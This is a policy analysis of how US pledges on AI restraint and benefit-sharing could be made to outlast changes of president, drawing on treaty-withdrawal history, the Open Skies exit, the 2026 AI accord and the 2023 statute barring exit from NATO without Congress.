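# Making US pledges on AI restraint and benefit-sharing outlast changes of administration

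## What the pledges are and how an election can undo them

The United States is home to most of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, so other governments care what the US government and those companies promise to do with them. Some promises are to hold back from dangerous development, and others are to share the money, tools or know-how that AI yields. Hardly any are treaties, which need the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. A president serves for four years, or eight at most, so an ambitious promise will likely have to be kept under a president who did not make it and who may have campaigned against it.

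A *restraint pledge* is a promise not to build, train, deploy or use certain AI systems, or to do so only under stated conditions. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping made one when they met in China in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI). No written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement. Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower pledge in Lima two years earlier, to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control, and the White House did include that pledge in its published account of the meeting.

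A *benefit-sharing pledge* is a promise to give other countries money, compute (the chips and data centres used to train and run AI), access to models, or other gains from AI. In September 2024, four months before the administration changed, the State Department and a group of technology companies launched the Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) puts the pledge at $100 million, for training and wider access to AI in developing countries.

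### The commitment problem

Suppose a country could build its own frontier AI, meaning systems as capable as the best of the day. The United States might prefer that it didn't, because each extra competitor adds to the pressure to cut corners on safety. Dennis and colleagues describe a possible bargain in which the leading state commits to share part of its windfall and some useful technologies, and the other state cuts back its own AI investment. If the commitment is credible, the other state may do better than it would in a "risky and uncertain winner-takes-all race".

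The problem is that the partner makes its sacrifices first. It cancels data centres, lets its engineers leave for jobs abroad, and then waits, perhaps ten years, for gains that a president not yet elected will have to deliver. If that president declines, the partner cannot simply go back to where it started. Dennis and colleagues point out that a country that had planned on benefits and then lost them could end up more vulnerable and more dependent than before.

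A little algebra shows how much turns on the odds. Let V be what the partner's own AI programme is worth to it, B the worth of the promised benefits if they arrive, and R what the partner has left if it gives up the programme and the benefits do not arrive. B is larger than V, or there would be no deal, and V is larger than R. If q is the probability that the United States keeps its word, the partner gains from the bargain only when

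qB + (1 − q)R > V, that is, when q > (V − R) / (B − R).

Take invented figures: V = 100, B = 150, R = 40. The partner then needs q to be above 55%. Now suppose that each new president keeps the inherited promise with a probability of 80%, and that a broken promise stays broken. After one change of president q is 80%, after two it is 64%, and after three it is 51%, which is too low. A bargain that makes sense over one election fails over three, although no single president was especially likely to break it. (The 80% is made up; the statistical work on how long commitments survive tries to do better.)

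Washington could rescue the deal by promising more. With B at 300, the partner needs a q of only 23%. But whoever has to pay for a bigger promise has more reason to break it, so q may fall as B rises. Washington could instead leave the partner better off after a breach, for instance by paying part of the money early or putting the data centre on the partner's soil. With R at 80 and everything else as before, the partner needs a q of 29%. Finally, Washington could raise q itself by making the promise harder to break.

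Advanced AI may make this problem worse than it is in ordinary diplomacy. A country usually hesitates to break its word because it will need partners again. If the leader in AI gained a large enough economic and military advantage, it might need partners much less, and this would happen at about the time the promised benefits became most valuable.

### Making breach costly and taking the option away

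Most commitments work by adding consequences for breaking them. If a president announces a promise in public beside a foreign leader, dropping it will embarrass the country. An agreement may also include penalties, or a partner may threaten to withdraw cooperation on something else. But a later president can still decide to accept these consequences and leave.

Other commitments prevent a later president from backing out, or are meant to. Once the Treasury has paid money into a fund abroad, the next president cannot withhold it. A law may bar the president from withdrawing. A partner that holds the chips in a building it owns and polices can keep them without Washington's goodwill, though it may still depend on American suppliers for spare parts and software.

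The difference matters most against a *determined administration*, one that wants out of a commitment and accepts lawsuits, delay and diplomatic damage to get out. Those consequences do little to deter people who have already decided to accept them. They are still useful, because few administrations are determined about everything they inherit, and a promise that is easy to keep and mildly awkward to break can survive for years through inattention. But a partner that is giving up its own frontier programme can hardly rely on inattention.

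Making AI benefits irreversible carries its own risks. Access to a model through an American company's servers is the easiest benefit to monitor and also the easiest to cut off. A copy of the model itself can't be taken back once it is handed over, and for the same reason its use can't be controlled. Dennis and colleagues cite modelling work on AI competition which suggests that sharing technology can narrow the gap between leader and follower, and so draw the follower into a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. Money largely avoids this problem, since a government can give it permanently without handing over a dangerous capability, though the recipient could spend it on one.

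Restraint pledges are even harder to sustain than benefit-sharing pledges. A government can pay a promised sum up front, but it can't deliver ten years of restraint in advance. Every president has to keep choosing not to build the system. Mechanisms that rely on early payment therefore suit benefit-sharing pledges, while restraint pledges need a law, a company's own rules, or a partner with some control over the equipment.

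### Five questions and two tests

Five questions bring out how firmly any such device would hold.

1. Who can undo the commitment? It may be the president, Congress, a company's board, a foreign partner, or several of them separately.
2. By what act? Formal withdrawal is only one possibility. An administration can also resort to *hollowing out*: it stays formally inside a commitment while it withholds the money, staff or cooperation that make it work.
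3. How fast? A partner with a year's warning can rebuild something. A partner with a day's warning can't.
4. At what cost to those who undo it, in money, lost votes, or lost cooperation?
5. Who can stop it in court? Federal courts hear only people with *standing*, that is, with a concrete injury of their own, and a great many broken promises injure nobody in the sense that judges require.

The answers depend on how much power opponents of the commitment hold, so each device needs two tests. In the weaker test, a *president acting alone*, the White House is hostile but Congress passes no new law. In the stronger test, a *president with Congress*, the hostile White House also has majorities that can repeal a statute or cut off its funding. A law against withdrawal may work very well in the weaker test but be almost useless in the stronger one, because the hostile majority can repeal that law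 too.

### The record of US AI pledges since 2023

In July 2023 the Biden White House announced voluntary commitments by seven companies, among them OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic. The companies promised to test new models for dangerous abilities before release, protect the models from theft, and share information about risks. More companies joined later. The signatories said they intended to keep the commitments until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

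In October of that year Biden went further with an executive order on AI. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents wide powers over industry, to require developers of the largest models to notify the government of training runs and hand over their safety test results. The Commerce Department proposed a regulation in September 2024 to make the reporting routine, but did not finish it.

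Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, along with dozens of Biden's other orders. The order did very badly on all five questions. The president could undo it with a signature, and he did so within hours of taking the oath. This did him no visible political harm, since his party's platform had promised it, and nobody has a legal right to keep an executive order in force. Three days later he signed another order directing officials to identify what agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend or rescind the parts that conflicted with the new policy. A finished reporting rule would have slowed him a little, because agencies must normally publish a proposal and take comments before they repeal a regulation.

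Trump did not revoke the company commitments, and could not have, since they were the companies' own promises. But the administration that had received them was out of office. In March 2025 Anthropic removed its page about the commitments from its website and, after a watchdog group noticed, said that it still stood by them. No official was responsible for checking whether any signatory still did. The Federal Trade Commission can in principle treat a broken public promise as deception of consumers, but only if its leaders choose to.

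The change of course was visible abroad within weeks of the inauguration. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, about sixty signatories, including China and India, endorsed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The United States broke no pledge by refusing, since it had not promised to sign. But the Biden administration had signed a comparable declaration at Bletchley Park in 2023, and any partner that took that signature as a settled American position found out fifteen months later that it was not.

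Trump made every one of these reversals without needing Congress to act, although Republicans had majorities in both chambers throughout this period.

His administration has since made pledges of its own. On 29 September 2026, he and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The text is one page long, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, for example for signs of hacking or help with biological weapons, and to have an internal team and outside reviewers check those controls. The accord is a conditional restraint pledge, since it lets the companies keep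 building with safeguards.

Officials and signatories met on 3 December to set deadlines for the accord, CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Each also "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the January date. The deadlines make a failure easier to see but do not create a penalty for it. The accord rests on the companies' wish to stay on good terms with this White House and fend off stricter rules, and both motives could weaken under a new president. A company can leave by ceasing to comply, and an administration can let the accord lapse by no longer calling meetings. Policy can also reverse without an election. Crowell & Moring note that in June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary system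 for government scrutiny of frontier models before release, and they read the September accord as a step in the opposite direction.

Four days before the accord, after Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a US-China dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) quotes both governments' statements, which agree on nearly everything except whether to call the subject AI or SI. This is a political commitment, a public promise between governments that is not legally binding, and it commits them only to talk. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the text defines an "incident" and who would handle communications on each side. Only the two leaders' interest and the next scheduled meeting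 keep the dialogue going. Biden's officials also opened an AI dialogue with China, but it met only once before he left office, in Geneva in May 2024.

### Congress after the 2026 midterms

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026 (Associated Press, *Democrats win the US House and Senate*). They will control both from January 2027, for the last two years of a Republican president's term. The National Law Review's *2026 Midterm Election* (2026) reported at least 54 senators for them, counting allied independents, with Alaska and Mississippi still undecided, and projected more than 250 of the 435 House seats.

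This protects existing laws well. Trump cannot expect the new majorities to repeal a statute that binds him, so until January 2029 the main threat to those laws is a president acting alone. Some Democrats strongly want new laws. Representative Yassamin Ansari, quoted by VOA, called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. But Trump has promised vetoes, and an override takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member votes. Given the numbers above, Democrats would need as many as 13 Republican senators and nearly 40 Republican representatives. Their more likely route is to put a restraint or a spending commitment into a defence or budget bill that the president wants passed.

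Whatever lawmakers pass would face a harder test after the elections of November 2028, which will choose a president, the whole House and a third of the Senate. By late January 2029, one party could again control the presidency and both chambers.

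## How a president ends treaties and executive agreements without Congress

A president who takes office in January 2029 will be able to withdraw the United States from almost any international agreement, including treaties that two-thirds of the Senate approved, without asking Congress. The Constitution specifies how the United States joins a treaty but not how it leaves one. Congress and the president shared the decision to leave for most of the nineteenth century, but presidents have since taken it over.

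### The four forms and their exits

An American promise to another country can take four forms. For a *treaty*, the president negotiates the text, two-thirds of the senators present vote for it, and the president then decides whether to ratify it. An *agreement approved by statute*, such as the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), needs only an ordinary law. An *agreement on the president's own authority* needs no vote. Both of these agreements are binding, and lawyers call both executive agreements. A *political commitment*, such as the US-China dialogue on AI, has no legal force.

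Well over 90% of the international agreements the United States has made since the late 1930s have been executive agreements rather than treaties, according to scholars cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Scope of the President's Article II Foreign Policy Authorities* (2025).

It is unclear how much a president can promise without a vote in Congress. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld Jimmy Carter's deal with Iran to free American hostages, under which Ronald Reagan suspended Americans' lawsuits against Iran. The justices relied partly on Congress's long tolerance of such settlements and did not decide how far the power extends to other subjects. Congress has also required the Senate's consent or a statute for any agreement to make "militarily significant" cuts in forces or weapons, the Congressional Research Service notes. A pledge to give up certain military AI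 systems might need the same approval.

Treaties and executive agreements bind the United States equally under international law. The normal way to leave either is through the exit clause in its text, which often requires written notice and a wait of six months or a year. The president or the secretary of state sends the notice, and it makes no difference to the other governments whether Congress agreed.

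Approval by statute does little to change this. In 2018 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the executive branch treats as binding on itself, concluded that the president could lawfully withdraw from NAFTA, according to Klehm's *OLC Releases Opinions on the President's Obligations* (2020). The Office of Legal Counsel (2018) noted that Congress had itself required an exit, because the trade law governing the negotiations allowed NAFTA a faster procedure in Congress only if member countries could end the agreement "upon due notice". But only Congress can repeal a statute, so spending or licensing rules that it wrote into domestic law stay in force after the president leaves the agreement, unless the statute ties them to membership.

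The Paris Agreement on climate change shows how little a president has to do to leave an agreement. Barack Obama joined it without going to the Senate, Donald Trump left it in his first term, and Joe Biden rejoined on his first day in office. To leave a second time, Trump signed a letter to the UN Secretary-General, *Notification of Withdrawal on Behalf of the United States of America* (2025). The UN notice *Paris Agreement* (2025) dates the withdrawal to 27 January 2025, a week after the inauguration. It took effect a year later.

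### How presidents came to act alone

In 1798, on the verge of an undeclared naval war with France, Congress passed a law declaring that four treaties with that country were no longer "legally obligatory", and President John Adams signed it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026), Congress has never again tried to end a treaty without relying on the president to notify the other side. Adams apparently sent France no notice, and French negotiators later argued that the law had not released the United States from its obligations.

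For the next hundred years Congress and the president usually acted together. Congress authorised or instructed the president to give notice, or approved a notice already sent. In 1846 it authorised James Polk to end the joint occupation of Oregon with Britain. His secretary of state, James Buchanan, told the American envoy in London that the president had a duty to conform to Congress's decision, although the resolution left the matter to Polk's discretion. Other presidents resisted Congress, as Rutherford Hayes did in 1879 when he vetoed a bill directing him to end two articles of a treaty with China.

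William McKinley's administration broke with earlier practice in 1899 by ending parts of a commercial treaty with Switzerland without a vote in either chamber. Ten years later, executive-branch officials still described joint action with Congress in a memorandum as the more "effective and unquestionable" method. Calvin Coolidge acted alone in 1927 to leave an anti-smuggling convention with Mexico, Franklin Roosevelt acted alone more often, and unilateral withdrawal became the norm over the twentieth century. Jack Goldsmith, a law professor who once headed the Office of Legal Counsel, writes in Executive Functions' *Can Trump Defy Congress and Pull Out of the North Atlantic Treaty?* that Trump left five Senate-approved treaties in his first term and Biden left at least one, a tax treaty with Hungary.

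Congress has still occasionally ordered a president to end an agreement, as its earlier laws did. In 1986 it overrode Reagan's veto of a law that required the secretary of state to end an air services agreement with South Africa, and the administration complied while objecting. But the Office of Legal Counsel could find no law before 2019 that tried to keep a president in an agreement he wanted to leave.

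### Goldwater v. Carter

Only one challenge to a president's exit from a treaty has reached the Supreme Court. In December 1978 Carter announced that he would recognise the government in Beijing and end the 1954 defence treaty with Taiwan. Congress had expected this and earlier that year had passed a law expressing its "sense" that the president should consult it first, but such wording is not binding. Carter went ahead, and twenty-five members of Congress, led by Senator Barry Goldwater, sued him.

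They won in the district court, which held that the president shared with Congress the power to end treaties. The court of appeals reversed on 30 November 1979, holding that Carter could end this particular treaty alone. Two weeks later, without written briefs or oral argument, the Supreme Court set aside the appeals court's judgment and ordered the district court to dismiss the case.

In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to President Carter's decision to end the treaty with Taiwan, but no single reason for the dismissal had the support of five justices. William Rehnquist, writing for four justices, called the dispute a political question, meaning one for Congress and the president to settle. The Constitution gave no rule for ending treaties, he reasoned, and different treaties might call for different procedures. Lewis Powell rejected that reasoning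 but voted to dismiss because Congress had taken no formal action against Carter's decision. He added that if it had, the Court would have had a duty to rule. Thurgood Marshall agreed with the result without explaining why. William Brennan would have upheld Carter's action, and the remaining two justices wanted to hear the case in full. The treaty ended on 1 January 1980.

The case therefore did not settle whether a president may withdraw from a treaty without Congress, or whether Congress may forbid it. It has still helped presidents, because dismissing a lawsuit leaves the withdrawal in place, and some lower courts have since adopted Rehnquist's reasoning even though it never had a majority. A judge dismissed the suit that Representative Dennis Kucinich and thirty colleagues brought against George W. Bush over his withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, as Persuasion's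 *Can Congress Prevent Trump From Exiting NATO?* recounts. Powell's opinion is more useful to anyone who wants a commitment to last, because it suggests that courts would have to rule if Congress passed a prohibition, as it did for NATO in 2023.

### The Open Skies exit

The Treaty on Open Skies let its 34 members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, and any member could leave on six months' notice. Trump's officials complained that Russia was breaking the rules and gaining more from the flights than the United States. In December 2019 Congress used the annual defence act to slow an exit. It required the secretaries of state and defence to inform four committees at least 120 days before the United States gave notice, and to certify that leaving served national security and that they had consulted the other members. Trump signed the act but said he would follow this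 provision only as far as his exclusive constitutional powers allowed.

On 22 May 2020 the two secretaries told Congress that the United States was leaving the Open Skies Treaty. They made both certifications but did not wait the 120 days. The exit took effect on 22 November, 59 days before Biden's inauguration, although Democrats, some Republicans and every other member of the treaty wanted the United States to stay, according to the European Leadership Network's *Open Skies* (2020).

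The waiting period would have left the final decision to Biden. If Trump had observed it, the notice could not have gone out before 19 September, and the exit could not have taken effect before 19 March 2021. By then Biden would have been president for two months and could have cancelled the notice. A former Canadian negotiator, Peter Jones, proposed that the other members stop the treaty's clock at one minute to midnight on 21 November and restart it under Biden. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Open Skies Treaty Withdrawal* reported that nothing came of the idea. Some members of Congress drafted a declaration that the exit had broken the law, but Congress never passed it. Biden might not have saved the treaty anyway, since he decided in 2021 not to rejoin, and Russia left later that year.

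### The claim of an exclusive power

Before the notice went out, the Office of Legal Counsel had advised the White House that it could ignore the 120-day requirement. The office set down its reasons in September, in *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020), and released the opinion in December, after the exit was complete. The opinion concludes that withdrawal from treaties is an *exclusive* power, which a president can use even when Congress has passed a law against it. That is a broader claim than presidents had usually made in public, and broader than a claim of *independent* power, which lets a president act when Congress has said nothing. The opinion cites internal memoranda from 1979 and 1988 that had reached the same conclusion.

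The argument for this conclusion is that only the president conducts diplomacy. The president alone negotiates treaties and may refuse to ratify one even after the Senate consents. On this view, using an exit clause is part of the same diplomacy, and a law that delays it sends foreign governments conflicting messages. The lawyers relied on *Zivotofsky v. Kerry*, a 2015 decision in which the Supreme Court struck down a law on how passports describe Jerusalem, because only the president may recognise foreign states. The Court thought the nation needed to speak "with one voice" on recognition, and the lawyers thought the same of leaving treaties. Supporters of presidential power also compare leaving a treaty to dismissing a cabinet secretary, which a president can do without the Senate even though the appointment required its consent.

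However, almost all the practice since 1899 took place while Congress was silent, so it is good evidence of an independent power but poor evidence of an exclusive one. The Office of Legal Counsel stressed that no treaty had ever stayed in force against a president's wishes, but it had also found no earlier law that tried to keep one in force. Goldsmith adds that the office's lawyers neglected the clause of the Constitution that lets Congress pass laws "necessary and proper" for carrying out the government's powers, including the power to make treaties. Recognition is not a close parallel either, because presidents already claimed it as theirs alone in the nineteenth century, when they still shared decisions about treaty exits with Congress.

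The objections seem stronger to an outsider, and Goldsmith thinks it far from certain that the Supreme Court would side with the office. But the Court can reject the claim only if someone has standing to bring a case. Until then the opinion guides the executive branch, and the Biden administration did not withdraw it. Any future president can cite it against a law that protects an AI pledge.

### The withdrawals of January 2026

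On 7 January 2026 Trump directed his agencies to leave 66 international bodies, 31 of them in the UN system. The list in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) does not distinguish between legal forms. It includes the UN climate convention, which is a treaty, alongside UN secretariat offices that no country joins and voluntary coalitions such as the Freedom Online Coalition. For the UN bodies, Trump defined withdrawal as ending participation or funding as far as the law permits, which covers ending either one without formally leaving, as well as formal exit.

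Leaving the climate convention also required a formal withdrawal, which the United Nations (2026) recorded on 27 February, seven weeks after the memorandum. It takes effect on 27 February 2027. The Senate had approved the convention without opposition in 1992. Neither the Senate nor Congress had limited withdrawal, so Trump needed only the independent power that most legal scholars accept, not the exclusive power his lawyers had claimed in 2020.

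By then the United States had already stopped acting like a member. During 2025 it skipped key meetings and did not file a required emissions report, according to Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal*. The article argues that the Senate's 1992 consent still stands, so a later president could rejoin without a new vote. Rejoining would take 90 days for the convention and another 30 for the Paris Agreement. If the consent does still stand, a president who applied on 20 January 2029 could be back in both by 20 May, and the next president could leave again just as easily.

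### The same AI pledge in each form

Suppose that in 2027 the United States makes a ten-year promise to a government that is giving up its own frontier AI programme. The United States will give the partner a fixed amount of American computing power each year, and no American developer will train a system above an agreed size without joint safety tests. The binding versions of the promise allow withdrawal on one year's notice, and Congress has passed no law against leaving. A president who opposes the promise takes office on 20 January 2029 and moves to end it that day.

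| Form | Votes needed to join | Act that ends it | Consent needed to leave | Earliest lawful end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of senators present | Written notice to the partner | None | 20 January 2030 |
| Agreement approved by statute | A majority in each chamber | Written notice to the partner | None | 20 January 2030 |
| Agreement on the president's own authority | None | Written notice to the partner | None | 20 January 2030 |
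| Political commitment | None | An announcement, or simply stopping | None | 20 January 2029 |

A treaty may need the votes of as many as 67 senators to be approved, but a president can end it as quickly as an agreement that nobody voted on. Treaties may still last longer on average, because one that wins that many votes is likely to have supporters in both parties. A president who withdraws mainly loses the trust of other governments. Courts are unlikely to intervene, and no ruling has ever kept the United States in a treaty.

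Votes in Congress help the partner more when they produce domestic law. If a statute requires developers to run the joint tests, a president can end the promise to the partner without Congress but needs Congress to repeal the developers' duty.

The negotiators could also ask for longer notice. A president can complete a one-year exit within a single term unless they decide to leave in its final year. With five years' notice, no president could finish an exit in one term, and a successor could cancel the notice before it took effect. Abraham Lincoln gave notice in 1864 that the United States was leaving a treaty on armaments on the Great Lakes, but later revoked the notice himself. Five years' notice would protect the partner's legal claim better than its supply of computing power, though, because a determined administration could stop deliveries on the first day and accept being in breach.

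## The 2023 law against leaving NATO without Congress

According to the Congressional Research Service, only one American law forbids a president to leave a treaty without approval from Congress or the Senate. Congress passed it in December 2023, as Section 1250A of the annual defence act, to keep the United States in NATO. A law of this kind is a *statutory bar*. Section 1250A is the closest thing to a model for an AI pledge that must survive a hostile president.

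The law's Senate sponsors were Tim Kaine, a Democrat, and Marco Rubio, a Republican who is now secretary of state. An earlier version reached the Senate's calendar in December 2019 but went no further (LegiList, 2019).

### Clause by clause

The law, published in govinfo's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, forbids the president to suspend, terminate, denounce or withdraw from the North Atlantic Treaty. Suspending a treaty means temporarily not complying with it, while the other three terms mean leaving it permanently. All four have the meanings given in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how countries make and end treaties. They therefore cover formal legal steps, and a president can do a lot of damage to an alliance without taking any of them.

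The law lets the president leave NATO if two-thirds of the senators present consent or if Congress passes an ordinary act, which needs only majorities in both chambers and the president's signature. A Senate bill, S. 2174, takes the second, easier route. According to the text on Congress.wiki, the bill would order the president to give notice of withdrawal within 30 days and declares that it satisfies Section 1250A.

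A separate clause bars the use of funds from any act to support, "directly or indirectly", an official's decision to leave without the same approval. Sending a notice of withdrawal costs almost nothing, so cutting off funds would hardly prevent one, but the clause may help Congress get a court to hear its case.

The president must also consult the foreign affairs committees of both chambers and notify them in writing of any "deliberation or decision" to leave, at least 180 days before acting. This notice clause is the weakest in practice, because Donald Trump ignored a similar 120-day requirement when he left the Open Skies Treaty in 2020. One other provision bars reading the law as a concession that presidents may withdraw from other Senate-approved treaties on their own, and a second keeps the remaining clauses in force if a court strikes one down.

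The Senate's version also had a clause authorising a lawsuit on behalf of Congress if a president left anyway, but negotiators from the two chambers removed it. Scott Anderson, a former State Department lawyer who first proposed the law, regretted the removal. His *What Congress Has Done—and What It Still Needs to Do—to Protect NATO* (2024) attributes it to an apparent request from the House. Brookings' *Envisioning the Legal Fight over NATO Withdrawal* (2026), a summary of a July 2026 meeting of congressional staff, academics and litigators, adds that the negotiators had to choose between dropping the clause and losing the whole provision. Some also disliked committing Congress to lawsuits decades ahead.

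### Getting a breach into court

If a president took office on 20 January 2029 and gave notice of withdrawal that day without asking Congress, US membership would end on 20 January 2030. Under Article 13 of the treaty, a member leaves one year after notifying the US government, which keeps the treaty's records and informs the other members, so the United States would in effect notify itself. A president who observed the 180-day rule could not give notice before 19 July 2029.

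Opponents would probably have to win in court during the year between notice and exit. A judge could call a lawsuit premature before the notice and too late after the exit. Some participants at the Brookings meeting disputed this deadline, arguing that an unlawful notice never starts the treaty's one-year period. That argument might save a lawsuit still undecided when the year ends, but a cautious lawyer would not rely on it.

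The harder problem is to find someone with standing. An ordinary citizen who values the alliance can't sue, because the injury is the same for everybody. The Brookings group went looking for people with an injury of their own and found surprisingly few:

- Americans who work directly for NATO could lose jobs that require citizenship of a member state. There may be fewer than 100 of them, and NATO could remove the injury by changing its staff rules.
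- Defence companies with contracts directly with NATO would lose money, but most would be reluctant to sue an administration that is also their customer. Smaller firms with awards from NATO's technology programme might be more willing.
- Virginia might sue through a state university or the city of Norfolk, both of which appear to hold contracts with the NATO command based there.

Congress has the most obvious grievance, but the Supreme Court held in *Raines v. Byrd* (1997) that individual members generally cannot sue over an injury to Congress as an institution. A whole chamber has a better chance. In 2020, a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington let the House sue over Trump's border wall because he was allegedly spending money that Congress had refused him. Anderson argues that the funds clause in Section 1250A would let either chamber use the same reasoning. However, the ruling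 was later vacated for unrelated reasons, so it is no longer binding.

Under an untested theory, 34 senators could also sue on their own. If the Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve an exit, 34 of the 100 senators can block one, and a president who leaves without asking the Senate has nullified their votes. But Section 1250A also allows exit by an ordinary act of Congress, so these senators would have to argue that part of the law they were defending was unconstitutional.

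The Democratic majorities that take over in January 2027 could partly make up for the missing clause without Trump's signature, because either chamber can authorise a lawsuit by its own resolution. A House authorisation lasts only until the next House convenes in January 2029, just before the inauguration. The Senate is a continuing body, so Anderson recommends a standing order there, which would stay in force until a later Senate revoked it. A Senate that agreed with the new president could do so quickly.

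Even if a plaintiff had standing, the government would still argue that treaty exits are a political question, as four justices said in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979). That argument looks weaker now. In 2012 the Supreme Court heard the case of a family who wanted their Jerusalem-born son's passport to list "Israel" as his birthplace, as a statute allowed. The State Department had refused, and lower courts had called the dispute a political question. The Supreme Court disagreed because the courts only had to decide whether a statute was constitutional, which they do routinely. Courts would have to decide the same kind of question in a case on Section 1250A. The Congressional Research Service therefore thinks standing may be the greater obstacle.

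### The Youngstown framework

In 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result and added an explanation of presidential power that courts have used ever since. He sorted cases by what Congress had done:

1. If Congress has authorised the president's action, the president's power is at its greatest.
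2. If Congress has said nothing, the case falls in a "zone of twilight" and may turn on circumstances.
3. If Congress has forbidden the action, the president's power is "at its lowest ebb". The president can win only by showing that the Constitution gives the power to the president alone, so that Congress had no right to interfere.

Before December 2023, leaving NATO fell into the second category, where presidents had acted freely for a century. Section 1250A moved it into the third. The Supreme Court appears not to have upheld a president in that category until 2015, when the same family's case returned to the Court as *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* and the family lost.

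Executive branch lawyers would rely on that decision again, as they did over Open Skies. The Constitution does not mention recognising foreign states, yet the Court found that the president alone has this power, based on his combined authority to receive ambassadors, negotiate treaties and nominate diplomats. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), on presidential immunity, the Court also counted dismissing certain officials as an exclusive power, which strengthens the comparison between leaving a treaty and dismissing an official. The lawyers would also argue that Congress's power to pass laws carrying out a treaty at home does not let it direct the president's dealings with other governments, and that a commitment to fight for an ally involves his role as commander in chief.

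Government lawyers could also argue from history. In the 2015 case, the justices gave little weight to presidents having consulted Congress about recognition, because cooperation did not prove that Congress shared the power. They would have given more weight to a law that directly contradicted a president's decision, but they found none. The nineteenth-century record on treaty exits might likewise show only that presidents chose to cooperate. This is a serious argument, stronger than the simple claim that presidents have long left treaties.

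Congress's lawyers would answer that the Constitution gives the Senate a role in treaties but no comparable role in recognizing foreign governments. They would add that Congress has its own powers over war, the armed forces and spending, and that in 2015 the Court declined to hold that the president has exclusive control over diplomacy in general. Long presidential practice would not necessarily settle the matter either. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Court struck down the legislative veto, which let Congress cancel executive decisions without passing a law, even though Congress had used it for decades.

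The government's list of past exits may also be weaker precedent than it seems. One participant at the Brookings meeting described research on a State Department list of treaties that presidents had supposedly ended alone. Many were old naturalisation agreements that the executive had ended in consultation with the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, after court rulings made them unenforceable. When Joe Biden signed Section 1250A, his administration considered objecting to it on constitutional grounds but decided not to, and a court might count that against a later president who objects.

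Most of the Brookings participants thought Congress should win, but they were not a random sample of lawyers, and Anderson was defending his own proposal. The Congressional Research Service is more cautious, concluding that existing precedent may not provide a clear answer. Congress seems to have the better arguments and would probably win, but a foreign government planning a decade ahead should allow for the possibility that Congress would lose.

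### What a court could order

The Brookings participants preferred to have a court declare that the United States had not left NATO rather than issue an order against the president personally, since a fight over whether courts can issue such an order might take the whole year. The officials who keep the treaty's records would be better defendants than the president. The facts would not be in dispute, so the case could move quickly, perhaps too quickly, because the Supreme Court could decide it on an emergency application without the full argument that such an important question deserves.

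A declaration would also help the other allies. Under Article 46 of the Vienna Convention, a country can sometimes invalidate its consent to a treaty if that consent manifestly violated a fundamental rule of its own law. Allies might extend this rule to an unlawful exit and keep treating the United States as a member. The next president could then say that the country had never left, which is safer than asking to rejoin.

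But a court can keep the United States in NATO far more easily than it can make the country a useful ally. Article 5, the promise of mutual defence, obliges each member to take only the action "it deems necessary" when another is attacked. The treaty requires little else of a member from day to day. Congress can try to add obligations through domestic law, as it did in 1979 when it provided for arms sales to Taiwan after Jimmy Carter ended the defence treaty. It can also refuse to confirm nominees, cut budgets or impeach. All of these require majorities still willing to resist the president.

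### The threats and troop cuts of 2026

On 1 April 2026, Trump threatened to leave NATO when allies would not help reopen the Strait of Hormuz during the American and Israeli war with Iran. He described membership as "beyond reconsideration". Senators Jeanne Shaheen, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, said the next day that Congress would not allow a withdrawal, according to Military Times' *Bipartisan group of senators vow to keep US in NATO* (2026). No notice of withdrawal followed. Raufoglu (2026) reported in *As Russia Tests Western Alliance, US Lawmakers Push ‘NATO Shield’ Bill* that by October senior officials were saying they had "no plans" to leave.

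Section 1250A may have helped keep the US in NATO, but the episode is weak evidence that it did. Trump reportedly came close to leaving in his first term too, before the law existed, and the US stayed.

Trump instead reduced the American contribution to NATO. In May the Pentagon announced that 5,000 troops would leave Germany, a decision that even the Republican chairmen of the two armed services committees criticised. Straight Arrow News' *Hegseth dreams of a NATO 3.0. Here’s what that might look like* also describes a planned withdrawal of 4,000 troops from Poland, and cuts to the warships, refuelling planes and surveillance aircraft that the United States had pledged to NATO for a crisis. But Trump also promised to send Poland 5,000 extra troops, the news site NOTUS reported. In June Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth began a six-month review of the forces that remained.

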